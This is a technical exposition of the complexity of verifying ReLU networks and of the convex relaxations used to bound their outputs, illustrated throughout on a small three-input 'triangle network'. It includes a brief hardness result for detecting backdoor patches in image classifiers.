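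The same criterion explains why some nonconvex problems are easy. Since xᵀQx is linear in the matrix xxᵀ, maximising it over vectors x of length 1 is equivalent to maximising a linear function over the convex hull of the matrices xxᵀ. That hull is the set of positive semidefinite matrices whose diagonal sums to 1, and separation can be done efficiently for this set. If the entries of x must instead all be 1 or −1, the hull is a version of the cut polytope, for which separation is NP-hard.

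A particular linear objective can be easy to optimise over a set that has no efficient separation, because the equivalence between separation and optimisation concerns all linear objectives over the set. For example, the cut polytopes of complete graphs, in which every two vertices are joined, have no efficient separation unless P = NP. But if the number of vertices is even, the objective that counts only the cut edges on a ring through all the vertices is easy to maximise, since putting the vertices alternately in two groups cuts every edge of the ring. Similarly, the hardness of the completely positive cone does not make every network hard to verify.

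## Hardness proofs for verifying ReLU networks

Deciding whether some input makes a ReLU network violate a property is NP-complete, and deciding whether no input does is coNP-complete. Both results hold even for networks with a single hidden layer. The proofs construct networks whose outputs encode a hard combinatorial problem, so they concern the worst case over all possible networks rather than the networks people usually train.

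### A network that counts satisfied clauses

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a verifier for ReLU networks and proved, by a reduction from satisfiability, that the verification problem is NP-complete. A ReLU is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero. Once we fix which ReLUs are active, every constraint is linear and we can solve the problem with a linear program. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states. The researchers tested their verifier on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations.

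A problem with many cases is not necessarily hard, because a better algorithm might avoid going through them all. A reduction from an NP-hard problem rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, unless P = NP. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, spells out such a reduction from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has n variables and m clauses, each joining three literals (variables or their negations) with "or". The network has one input z per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. But the inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to ensure that a value such as 0.5 never gives a higher output than a genuine assignment.

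For each variable a with input z, four ReLUs in the first hidden layer provide the values of its two literals:

α(a) = 2 ReLU(z − ½) − 2 ReLU(z − 1),

α(not a) = 2 ReLU(½ − z) − 2 ReLU(−z).

The value α(a) is 0 up to z = ½, rises to 1 at z = 1 and stays there. The value α(not a) is its mirror image, so at most one of the two is positive. For each clause, the second hidden layer takes the sum s of the three literal values and caps it at 1, using ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). The output adds up these capped sums.

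If every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of satisfied clauses. For any other input, rounding values above ½ to 1 and the rest to 0 never lowers the output. If a clause is false after rounding, all three of its literals had value 0 before rounding, so it contributed nothing. Every other clause contributed at most 1 before rounding and contributes exactly 1 afterwards. For example, at the inputs (0.8, 0.3, 0.9) the clause "a or b or not c" has literal values 0.6, 0 and 0, and contributes 0.6. After rounding to (1, 0, 1) it contributes 1.

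The maximum output is therefore m if the formula is satisfiable and at most m − 1 if it is not. The property "the output is at most m − ½ for every input" holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The network has only 4n + 2m + 1 neurons, so a fast verifier would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

### Finding a violation and proving safety

For this network, a violation is a satisfying assignment of the formula, so proving safety means proving that the formula is unsatisfiable. Wurm therefore lists finding a violation as NP-complete and proving safety as coNP-complete. When Katz and colleagues call verification NP-complete, they mean finding a violation.

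Wurm classifies other properties by their quantifiers, using a theorem that Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985. A property of the form "for every input, …" is in coNP if the rest of it consists of linear conditions on the neurons' values. Three properties of this form are coNP-complete for ReLU networks: that two networks compute the same function, that the output does not depend on a secret part of the input, and that a risk score never falls when a given risk factor rises.

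Detecting a backdoor is harder. A backdoored image classifier behaves normally except on images containing a certain patch, which it always assigns to the class the attacker chose. Detection means deciding whether some patch makes the classifier assign that class to every image containing it. Wurm proves that, when the patch's pixels come from a finite set of values, this problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which consists of questions of the form "is there a y such that for every z …". A scanner that makes polynomially many calls to a perfect robustness verifier therefore cannot decide every case unless the hierarchy of complexity classes built from such alternating quantifiers collapses, which most theorists doubt. If the pixels can take any real value, the problem is still in Σ₂ᵖ, but nobody has proved that it is equally hard.

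### One hidden layer

The network for 3-SAT has two hidden layers. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange showed in 2021 that the search for a violation is NP-complete for much simpler networks, including networks with one hidden layer. The maximum-cut network, with its two ReLUs per edge, gives a short proof of the hardness part, because its maximum over the unit box is the size of the graph's largest cut. To decide whether a graph has a cut with at least k edges, ask a verifier whether

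g(x) ≤ k − ½ for every x in the box.

The maximum is a whole number, so the network is safe exactly when no such cut exists. Verification is therefore coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, no biases, and two incoming weights per neuron, each 1 or −1.

For the triangle network, checking the threshold of 2.7 means checking whether some cut contains all three edges. The triangle is the smallest graph for which the simple bound of 1 per edge is not exact. In a graph with one edge, or with two edges in a row, some cut contains every edge, so the bound is exact.

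### Approximating the maximum

A verifier does not always need the exact maximum, and for some networks a rough estimate is easy to get. In the maximum-cut network, for example, a random corner of the box gives at least half of the maximum on average. But Froese, Grillo and Martin Skutella proved in 2025 that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any constant factor is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee such an estimate for all ReLU networks unless P = NP.

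Wurm's network for 3-SAT shows why approximating the maximum is also hard. Subtracting m − 1 from its output and applying one more ReLU gives a network whose maximum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and whose output is 0 everywhere if it is not. An algorithm guaranteed to come within a factor of a million of the true maximum would have to return 0 for an unsatisfiable formula and a positive number for a satisfiable one, so it would solve 3-SAT.

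### Networks with few inputs

These reductions need one input for every variable or vertex, but a network that controls a machine may have only a few measurements as inputs. In that case, a verifier can check the regions on which the network is linear one by one.

With d inputs, each of the n neurons in the first hidden layer switches on or off at a hyperplane. For fixed d, these hyperplanes divide the input space into at most on the order of n^d regions. Within one region the first layer is linear, so the n neurons of the second hidden layer divide it by hyperplanes again. With ℓ layers, including the output layer, this gives at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. A linear program finds the maximum on each region. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the whole procedure takes n^((ℓ−1)d) steps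 times a polynomial in the input size N.

The triangle network has six ReLUs but only three switching planes, since both ReLUs of a pair switch where their two inputs are equal. The planes divide the cube into six regions, one for each ordering of the inputs. Where x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃, for example, g = 2(x₃ − x₁), which is at most 2. Six linear programs, one per region, are enough to prove g ≤ 2.7.

The number of regions grows quickly with d. A single hidden layer of 100 neurons can create 5,051 regions with two inputs, about 79 million with five, and about 2 × 10¹³ with ten. Froese and colleagues prove that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in d, even with one hidden layer. This means that no algorithm can solve it in a running time that is some function of d times a fixed power of N, such as 2^d · N³.

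The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the unproven assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) stands for any function that grows more slowly than n. It rules out a running time of 2^(√n), for instance, but not 1.3ⁿ. It is stronger than P ≠ NP. It implies that any algorithm for finding k vertices that are all joined to one another in a graph with N vertices has a running time in which the exponent of N grows at least in proportion to k.

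The proof by Froese and colleagues turns this clique problem into a network with only k inputs. The vertices come in k colours, and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour. The proof assigns a whole number to each vertex and an input to each colour. Setting an input to the number of a vertex of its colour selects that vertex. The numbers form a Sidon set, meaning that all sums of two of them are different, so the sum of two inputs identifies the pair of selected vertices.

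The network adds up two types of spike, each built from three ReLUs:

- For each colour, a function of that colour's input has a spike of height 1 at the number of each vertex of the colour.
- For each pair of colours, a function of the sum of their two inputs has a spike of height 1 at each sum that corresponds to an edge.

Suppose the first colour has the vertices 1 and 2, the second has 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 2 and 4. The four possible sums are 5, 6, 9 and 10, and only 6 has an edge spike. The input (2, 4) gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, whereas (1, 4) gives 2. In general, the maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if a clique exists and at least 1 lower otherwise. The spikes are narrow enough that inputs between the whole numbers cannot close this gap.

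An algorithm whose running time had an exponent that grew more slowly than the number of inputs would therefore find cliques faster than the hypothesis allows. The constructions with one hidden layer use few weights per neuron and only moderately large numbers, so the problem remains hard even when weights are small or sparse.

Having few inputs helps less as the network gets deeper. If the depth is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even with a single input. This is because one number can encode a list in its digits, as 472 encodes 4, 7 and 2, and successive layers can extract the digits one at a time. Froese and colleagues use this to show that, under the hypothesis, the exponent cannot in general grow more slowly than (ℓ + d)².

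Enumeration is nearly optimal in this sense, but much faster algorithms may still exist. Froese and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can run in n^(cd) steps for some constant c below 1. With n = 100 and d = 10, halving the exponent would reduce 10²⁰ steps to 10¹⁰.

### Random noise in the weights

The weights in these constructions fit together exactly, so small random changes might destroy the hard instances. Such changes have a similar effect on the simplex method for linear programs, which can take exponentially many steps on specially built inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed in 2004 that slight random changes to any input make the method's expected running time polynomial. This kind of argument, which averages over the noise for each input and then takes the worst case over inputs, is called smoothed analysis.

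Soltanalian argues that exact ReLU verification has no such guarantee. In his model, an adversary chooses the network. Every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, is rounded to a fixed number of binary digits, and is clipped to the interval from −2 to 2. He proves that no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every choice of network, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. The result holds at σ = 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) for networks with one hidden layer and original weights between −1 and 1.

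The proof again starts from 3-SAT, with four ReLUs per clause. A literal has the value x if it is a variable and 1 − x if it is a negated variable. A clause with literal values p, q and r contributes

⅔ [ReLU(p − ½) + ReLU(q − ½) + ReLU(r − ½)] − ReLU((p + q + r)/3 − ⅓).

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this equals t/3 − (t − 1)/3 = ⅓ if t ≥ 1 of the literals are true, and 0 if none are. So every satisfied clause contributes exactly ⅓.

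Fractional inputs do not help here either. Let δ be the distance of a literal's value from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Since ⅔ ReLU(p − ½) = (p − δ)/3, the clause's contribution simplifies to

min{L, ⅓} − D, where L = (p + q + r)/3 and D is the sum of the three distances divided by 3.

Rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. If a clause is true after rounding, it contributes ⅓, and it cannot have contributed more before. If it is false after rounding, each literal's value equalled its distance from 0, so L = D and the clause contributed at most 0 before rounding. The maximum over the box is therefore exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment leaves unsatisfied.

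With noise, a gap of one clause between this maximum and the threshold would be too small, because the total effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. Soltanalian therefore uses a theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The maximum is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 3m/10 for a formula of the second kind. A threshold of 19m/60, halfway between these values, leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.

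Each parameter can shift the output by at most a constant times its own change, and these constants add up to at most 23m. The average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable is about 0.80, so at σ = 2⁻¹¹ the noise shifts the output by at most 23m × 0.80/2048 on average, or about 0.009m, compared with a margin of about 0.017m. Because the total shift combines many independent changes, it is rarely far from its average, and the probability that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). The construction has at least 64 clauses (m ≥ 64), so this probability is below 0.04%.

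If a verifier were fast on average after noise, one could therefore build the network, add the noise, run the verifier with a time limit and tell which kind of formula it was. Soltanalian also tested the scaling on networks made of up to 128 small blocks. The noise level at which his guarantee failed half the time stayed near 0.0011 when every block added to the margin, but fell to 0.0000085 when only one block did.

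The result concerns adversarially chosen networks, and he says it does not predict the running time on trained ones. The noise is small compared with the weights and applies only to the weights and biases, not to the input box or the threshold. He discloses that he used language models substantially to explore the proof and draft the report, but at least the rounding argument is short enough to check by hand.

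### Uncertain weights

Wurm considers weights that are known only to within a tolerance, rather than random, as in analogue chips or faulty memory. He proves that deciding whether some permitted weights and some permitted input together produce a bad output is complete for ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. This class contains every problem that reduces in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes NP, and most researchers expect it to be larger.

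When the weights are known, each layer computes sums of constants times unknowns. Uncertain weights are themselves unknowns, so the layers multiply unknowns together, and repeated multiplication gives polynomials of high degree. This makes the problem hard even for networks without ReLUs. The reduction starts from systems of equations of the forms u + v = w and uv = 1, for unknowns between ½ and 2. It fixes the network's input at 1, so that a neuron with one uncertain incoming weight has that weight as its value. Multiplying this value by a second uncertain weight gives the product of the two weights, which the output condition requires to be 1.

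For example, the equations v + v = u and uv = 1 have only one solution in this range, u = √2 and v = 1/√2. Both numbers are irrational, so no list of rational weights can represent the solution exactly. This problem does not arise when the weights are known and rational, because every violation then has a short rational witness.

The problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even when the tolerance shrinks as any fixed inverse power of the number of weights. But the proof requires some weights to appear in two places in the network, as they do in convolutional layers. Wurm leaves open the case where every weight varies independently and the case where only one weight is faulty.

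### Networks that are easy to verify

A network without activation functions computes an affine function, a · x + b. This function reaches its maximum over a box when each input is at its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and at its lower limit otherwise. If the inputs must satisfy more complicated linear conditions, solving one linear program gives the maximum.

The same method works for a ReLU network on a region where no ReLU switches. A neuron is unstable on a region if its input takes both negative and positive values there, and stable otherwise. If a network has u unstable neurons, we can find its maximum by solving at most 2^u linear programs, however many stable neurons it has. That is 1,024 programs for 10 unstable neurons and about 10¹⁵ for 50. All six neurons of the triangle network are unstable on the whole cube. On the smaller region where x₁ is at most 0.2, x₂ is at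 least 0.9 and x₃ is between 0.3 and 0.8, all six are stable, and g = 2(x₂ − x₁), which is at most 2.

If raising any input never lowers a network's output, the output's maximum over a box is at the corner where every input is largest, so one evaluation finds it. Checking whether an arbitrary network has this property is coNP-complete, but a ReLU network with no negative weights always has it.

#### Input-convex networks

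An input-convex network may have negative weights in its first layer but not in later ones. Because ReLU is convex and never decreases, every neuron and the output are then convex functions of the inputs. The triangle network is an example, because its six output weights are all 1.

The minimum of such a network is easy to compute. Replacing each neuron's equation output = ReLU(input) with the two inequalities output ≥ 0 and output ≥ input gives a linear program. Its minimum is exact because every later weight is nonnegative, so making a neuron's output too large can never lower the final value. Maximising the output is NP-hard, since maximum-cut networks are input-convex. It is therefore easy to prove that an input-convex network's output never falls below a given threshold, but NP-hard in general to decide whether it ever exceeds a given threshold.

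Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the output can change, are also easier for these networks. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, computing the exact constant over all inputs is NP-hard whichever of the usual norms measures the change in the input. For input-convex networks of any depth, Froese and colleagues give algorithms for two norms:

- If the change in the input is the sum of the changes in its coordinates, 2d linear programs are enough.
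- If it is the largest change in any coordinate, 2^d linear programs are enough.

In the first case, the constant is the largest absolute value of any gradient entry. In the second, it is the largest sum of the absolute values of a gradient's entries. The gradients of an input-convex network lie in a polytope that linear inequalities describe compactly, so each linear program maximises one signed entry, or one signed sum, over that polytope. On the six regions of the triangle network, the gradients are the six orderings of (2, −2, 0), so the constants are 2 and 4. For norms between these two, such as the Euclidean norm, proofs by several groups in 2026 make it unlikely that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d.

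These methods work only when the signs of the weights guarantee convexity. Deciding whether an arbitrary ReLU network computes a convex function takes polynomial time if the network has one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues show that the problem is hard with two hidden layers.

#### Certificates for convex classifiers

A convex function can certify one of two classes with a single evaluation and one subgradient. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" when f(x) > 0, where f is convex, and let s be a subgradient of f at x. If no coordinate changes by more than r, then

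f(y) ≥ f(x) + s · (y − x) ≥ f(x) − r‖s‖₁,

where ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of s. The answer therefore stays "positive" for every change smaller than f(x)/‖s‖₁. For example, let f = g − 0.5, where g is the triangle network. At (0.2, 0.7, 0.4), f is 0.5 and (−2, 2, 0) is a subgradient, so the certified radius is 0.5/4 = 0.125. This is the best possible, because f is 0 at (0.325, 0.575, 0.4).

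A feature-convex classifier applies the convex function f to features φ(x) instead of to x. If changing the input by r changes no feature by more than Kr, the certified radius is f(φ(x))/(K‖s‖₁), where s is now a subgradient of f at φ(x). The classifier need not be convex in x. For example, with a single input x and the features x and |x|, the function 0.5 − |x| is linear in the features and K = 1. It is positive only for x between −0.5 and 0.5, which is impossible for a convex function of x defined on the whole line.

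The subgradient gives no certificate for inputs classified as "negative", because such a certificate would require an upper bound on f. One-sided certificates can still be enough when attackers benefit from only one kind of error. Spammers, for instance, want a filter to mistake spam for ordinary mail.

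## How convex relaxations verify a network

A verifier can bound a network's output from above by replacing the nonconvex equations that describe the neurons with convex constraints. These constraints allow everything the network can compute and also some combinations of values that it cannot. The methods differ in how many impossible combinations they allow and how long they take. On the triangle network, the four kinds of relaxation below give upper bounds of 6, 3, about 2.598 and 2. Only the last two prove that g ≤ 2.7.

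### Why a larger set gives a valid bound

Let S be the set of all combinations of inputs and neuron values that the network can produce for inputs in the box, and let R be any set that contains S. The largest output over R is at least the largest output over S, because every member of S is also in R. So if no member of R has an output above the threshold τ, the network is safe. This argument holds whether or not R is convex, and convexity matters only because it usually makes the maximum over R easy to compute.

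If the maximum over R is above τ, the result doesn't show whether the network is safe. The point that reaches the maximum may be in R but not in S, in which case no input produces it. A well-designed verifier then returns "unknown", as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* specifies, although Brown and colleagues write that a relaxed verifier may suggest that a safe network is unsafe. The verifier can also run the network on the input part of the solution. If the output there is above τ, that input is a witness that the network is unsafe. If not, the network may still be safe or unsafe.

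### The triangle relaxation of one ReLU

Consider a single ReLU with input d and output z, and suppose that d lies between l and u, where l < 0 < u. The possible pairs (d, z) form a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The convex hull of this line is the triangle with those three points as corners:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ d, z ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l).

The triangle is convex and contains the bent line. No smaller convex set contains the line, because all three corners of the triangle are on it. Salman and colleagues credit this relaxation to Rüdiger Ehlers, who proposed it in 2017.

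The first two inequalities describe the epigraph of ReLU, which is convex, so the relaxation allows no outputs smaller than ReLU's. The third replaces the hypograph, which is not convex, with everything on or below the secant, the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The input-output pairs that the relaxation allows but ReLU cannot produce therefore all lie above the graph of ReLU and on or below the secant.

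For d ≤ 0 the gap between the two is the height of the secant, which rises with d. For d ≥ 0 it is −l(u − d)/(u − l), which falls as d grows. The gap is therefore largest at d = 0, where it equals

−lu/(u − l).

On the interval from −1 to 1, the gap is ½, so the relaxation allows an output of ½ when the input is 0. On the interval from −0.1 to 1, the gap is only about 0.09. Halving both l and u halves the gap, and a stable neuron has no gap. A verifier therefore gains a lot from tight bounds on each neuron's input.

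The gap's effect on the answer depends on whether we minimise or maximise the triangle network's output. Minimising it uses only the lower sides of each triangle, which are exact, whereas maximising it pushes every neuron's output up towards the secant.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method computes only an interval for each neuron, one layer at a time. If the inputs x of a layer lie between the vectors l and u, then Wx + b lies between

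W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights with zeros elsewhere, and W⁻ contains the negative ones. Applying ReLU to both ends gives the intervals for the neurons' outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer.

In the triangle network every input is between 0 and 1, so every difference xᵢ − xⱼ is between −1 and 1, and every ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The sum of six such values is at most 6.

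This bound is three times the true maximum because the intervals contain no information about how neurons depend on one another. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) can each be 1, but not both at once. *Scaling Neural Network Verification* gives an example of the same kind of overestimate without ReLUs. If x₁ and x₂ are between −1 and 1, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic bounds their sum by 4. But the sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2. In a deep network these overestimates can multiply from layer to layer. But the method is fast, since it takes little more computation than running the network a few times.

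### The linear program over all triangles

A tighter method keeps the inputs x as variables and gives every unstable ReLU its own triangle. For the triangle network, let zᵢⱼ be the output of the neuron with input xᵢ − xⱼ. The relaxed problem is to maximise the sum of the six zᵢⱼ subject to

zᵢⱼ ≥ 0, zᵢⱼ ≥ xᵢ − xⱼ, zᵢⱼ ≤ (xᵢ − xⱼ + 1)/2, and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1.

For each edge, adding the secant inequalities of its two neurons cancels the x's and leaves zᵢⱼ + zⱼᵢ ≤ 1. Summing over the three edges gives an upper bound of 3. The program reaches this value at the centre of the cube, with every zᵢⱼ equal to ½, so 3 is its exact optimum. This bound is too loose to prove g ≤ 2.7. The solution is not a counterexample either, because the real network outputs 0 at the centre, so the verifier must return "unknown".

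The same calculation works for every graph, so the linear program's bound on a maximum-cut network is the total number of edges, whatever the size of the largest cut.

In a deeper network the program also needs the limits l and u for every neuron. This approach gets its tightest limits by solving two more linear programs for each neuron, one for l and one for u, over the layers before it. Salman and colleagues did this for networks trained on small images, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster with 1,000 nodes. They also proved that no method that relaxes each neuron separately can give tighter results than this program, which is known as the single-neuron barrier.

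### Backward bound propagation

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, gets a bound from the same triangles without a linear-programming solver. It uses one straight line above each unstable ReLU and one below it. The upper line is the secant. The lower line is z = ad, where the slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. To bound the output from above, the method works backwards:

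1. Write the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer's neurons.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line.
3. The result is a linear function of the previous layer's neurons. Repeat step 2 until only the inputs remain.
4. Maximise this linear function over the box, which takes one evaluation at a corner.

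A lower bound on the output uses the opposite lines and a minimum at the end.

For the triangle network, all six coefficients are 1, so step 2 uses six secants. Their sum is 3 for every x, which is the same bound the linear program gives.

The secants depend on l and u, so CROWN first has to find these limits for every neuron, usually by a backward pass that starts at that neuron. The limits affect how tight the final bound is. For example, suppose we add a neuron h = ReLU(g − 1), whose true maximum is 1. Interval arithmetic gives g ≤ 6, so the new neuron's input is between −1 and 5 and h is at most 5. The secant for those limits gives h ≤ (5/6)g, and substituting g ≤ 3 lowers the bound to 2.5. A backward pass from the new neuron shows that its input is at most 2, so the secant gives h ≤ (2/3)g and the bound falls to 2.

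In *Scaling Neural Network Verification*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin found the same effect on a larger scale. They used interval arithmetic for some of the bounds inside the network so that they could split the work between two graphics processors. On a shallow network, the resulting bounds matched those from ordinary CROWN up to rounding error, but on a six-layer network they differed from CROWN's by about 750.

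#### Any permitted slope gives a valid bound

The lower line comes from the two lower sides of the triangle. Multiply z ≥ d by a and z ≥ 0 by 1 − a, then add the results:

z ≥ ad.

This is valid for any a between 0 and 1, since neither multiplier is then negative. Choosing slopes is therefore the same as choosing multipliers for the dual of the linear program, and every feasible dual solution gives a valid bound. Salman and colleagues show that the backward pass computes such a solution layer by layer. A poor choice of slopes makes the bound looser but not wrong. With the same limits l and u, no choice gives a tighter bound than the linear program.

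The lower bound on the triangle network depends heavily on the slopes chosen for the lower lines. Suppose the lines have slope 1 for the neurons with inputs x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₁ − x₃, and slope 0 for the three with the opposite inputs. The lines then add up to 2(x₁ − x₃), whose minimum over the cube is −2, so the lower bound is −2. If all six slopes are equal, the lines of each opposite pair cancel and the lower bound is 0, which is the true minimum.

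Zhang and colleagues choose the slope that minimises the area between the lower line and ReLU. This area is al²/2 on the negative side and (1 − a)u²/2 on the positive side, so the best slope is 1 if u is at least |l|, and 0 otherwise. In their experiments on large networks, this rule let them certify perturbations up to 26% larger than an earlier method that gave both lines the same slope. On the triangle network, l = −1 and u = 1, so the area is ½ for every slope. The rule breaks this tie by setting every slope to 1, which gives the lower bound of 0, but some other slopes with the same area give −2.

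#### Optimising the slopes

The optimised version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes to improve the final bound. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced a gradient-based procedure for this. In the version described in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), each iteration computes the bound, changes every slope slightly in the direction that improves the bound, and then resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1.

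For the triangle network, two iterations are enough to raise the bound from −2 to 0. With the starting slopes, the lower lines add up to 2(x₁ − x₃), which is smallest at x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1 for any x₂. We take x₂ = ½. The bound changes with each neuron's slope at a rate equal to the neuron's input at this point. For the three neurons with slope 1, these inputs are −½, −½ and −1, so a step of size 0.5 lowers their slopes to 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The slopes of the opposite neurons rise from 0 to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The lower lines now add up to 0.5(x₁ − x₃), so the bound is −0.5. The minimum is at the same point, and a second step of size 1/6 raises the bound to 0.

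Changing the slopes does not affect the upper bound of 3, because that bound uses only the secants. The linear program over all triangles has an optimum of 3, so no dual solution can give an upper bound below 3.

The time CROWN needs grows like m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons each. In 2018, one processor core could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute. Optimising the slopes for T iterations takes T full backward passes, but these consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly.

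Memory is now often the tighter limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 GB for its weights alone. They therefore tried splitting each weight matrix across two processors and assembling it only when needed. This gave the same bounds as a single processor and cut peak memory use on wide networks by 34 to 39%.

### The semidefinite relaxation

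Since methods that treat each ReLU separately cannot get below 3 on the triangle network, a better bound needs constraints that link the neurons. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, obtain such constraints from a quadratic description of ReLU. The equation z = ReLU(d) is equivalent to

z ≥ 0, z ≥ d and z(z − d) = 0.

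With λ⁺ = z and λ⁻ = z − d, these are the ReLU conditions of the completely positive program. Again, only the last condition is nonconvex.

Let v be a vector containing the number 1, all the inputs and all the neuron outputs. The matrix P = vvᵀ then contains every product of two of these values, so the ReLU constraint z(z − d) = 0 becomes a linear equation in the entries of P. For an input x between 0 and 1, the limits become x² ≤ x, which is also linear in those entries. Any matrix of the form vvᵀ is positive semidefinite and has rank 1. The relaxation still requires P to be positive semidefinite but drops the rank requirement, which leaves a semidefinite program.

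#### The bound on the triangle network

The entries of a positive semidefinite matrix are the dot products of some set of vectors. The relaxation therefore replaces the number 1 with a unit vector e, each input with a vector Xᵢ, and each neuron's output with a vector Z. A variable's value is the dot product of its vector with e.

The condition x² ≤ x becomes ‖Xᵢ‖² ≤ Xᵢ · e, which puts Xᵢ in the ball of radius ½ centred at e/2. For a neuron with input vector D = Xᵢ − Xⱼ, the ReLU equation becomes Z · (Z − D) = 0. This makes a right angle at Z, so Z lies on the sphere that has the segment from 0 to D as a diameter. The largest value of Z · e on that sphere is

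(D · e + ‖D‖)/2.

The neuron with the opposite input has −D in place of D, so the pair contributes at most ‖D‖, the distance between Xᵢ and Xⱼ.

The bound on g is therefore the largest possible sum of the distances between three points in a ball of diameter 1. A sum of 3 would require every two of the points to be at opposite ends of a diameter, which is impossible for three points. The best arrangement is an equilateral triangle on a circle of radius ½, with sides of length √3/2, and the sum is

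3√3/2 ≈ 2.598.

No arrangement does better. With the centre of the ball as the origin, the sum of the three squared distances between the points equals three times the sum of their squared lengths, minus the squared length of their sum, so it is at most 3 × ¾ = 9/4. Three numbers whose squares add up to at most 9/4 have a sum of at most √(3 × 9/4) = 3√3/2, and this bounds the sum of the distances. Placing the triangle in a plane at right angles to e satisfies all the constraints, so this is the exact optimum of the semidefinite program, and it proves g ≤ 2.7.

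The earlier eigenvalue bound of 2.25 is better because it uses the fact that g has its maximum at a corner of the cube, which the semidefinite program does not use.

#### Comparison with the linear program

For a single ReLU, the semidefinite relaxation is never tighter than the triangle. If the input is between l and u, the semidefinite relaxation allows an output of up to √(−lu)/2 at input 0, while the triangle's secant allows up to −lu/(u − l). On the interval from −1 to 3, these bounds are about 0.87 and 0.75. They are equal only when l = −u. The semidefinite relaxation's advantage comes from treating many neurons together. A program can also include both sets of constraints.

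Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the gap between the linear and semidefinite bounds can grow with the size of the network. They consider a network with k inputs between −1 and 1, one hidden layer of m neurons with random weights of 1 or −1, and the sum of the neurons as output. The linear program's bound is always at least mk/2. The semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√k + k√m. When m = k, the ratio of the linear bound to the semidefinite bound grows at least in proportion to √k.

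Deeper networks need interval limits here too. Raghunathan and colleagues found that their method failed to certify more than 90% of the test images without constraints based on these limits at the intermediate layers.

#### Cost and low-rank methods

On a computer with four processor cores, the semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 for the linear program. The semidefinite program's matrix has a row for every neuron, and the time for each iteration of an interior-point method grows with the cube of the number of rows. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and special hardware.

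One way to reduce the computation is to write the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only a few columns. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) does this for the doubly nonnegative relaxation, which also requires every entry of the matrix to be nonnegative. With two columns, the solving time grew roughly in proportion to network size, and on small networks the result matched the exact answer in 95% of cases.

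However, the problem in Y is no longer convex, so a solver can stop at a local optimum. The value there may not be a valid bound, because the relaxation's true optimum may be worse. The method therefore also looks for dual multipliers that prove the point globally optimal. Many sets of multipliers can fit the same point, and only some of them may give a proof, so the method searches for the set that maximises the smallest eigenvalue of a certain matrix. If that eigenvalue is not negative, the bound is valid.

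The additional condition on the entries does not tighten the bound for the triangle network. The equilateral arrangement already has nonnegative dot products wherever the condition requires them, so the bound stays at 2.598.

Larger semidefinite programs form a hierarchy by including products of more than two variables. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) shows that the next level of this hierarchy is exact for networks with one hidden layer in which each unstable ReLU shares inputs with at most one other. This result doesn't cover the triangle network, because each of its neurons shares an input with all five others.

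### Relaxing a whole layer at once

The tightest convex relaxation of a layer is the convex hull of all its possible input-output pairs. The output of the triangle network is a linear function of its only hidden layer, and replacing a set with its convex hull does not change the maximum of a linear function. This joint hull therefore gives the exact maximum, 2.

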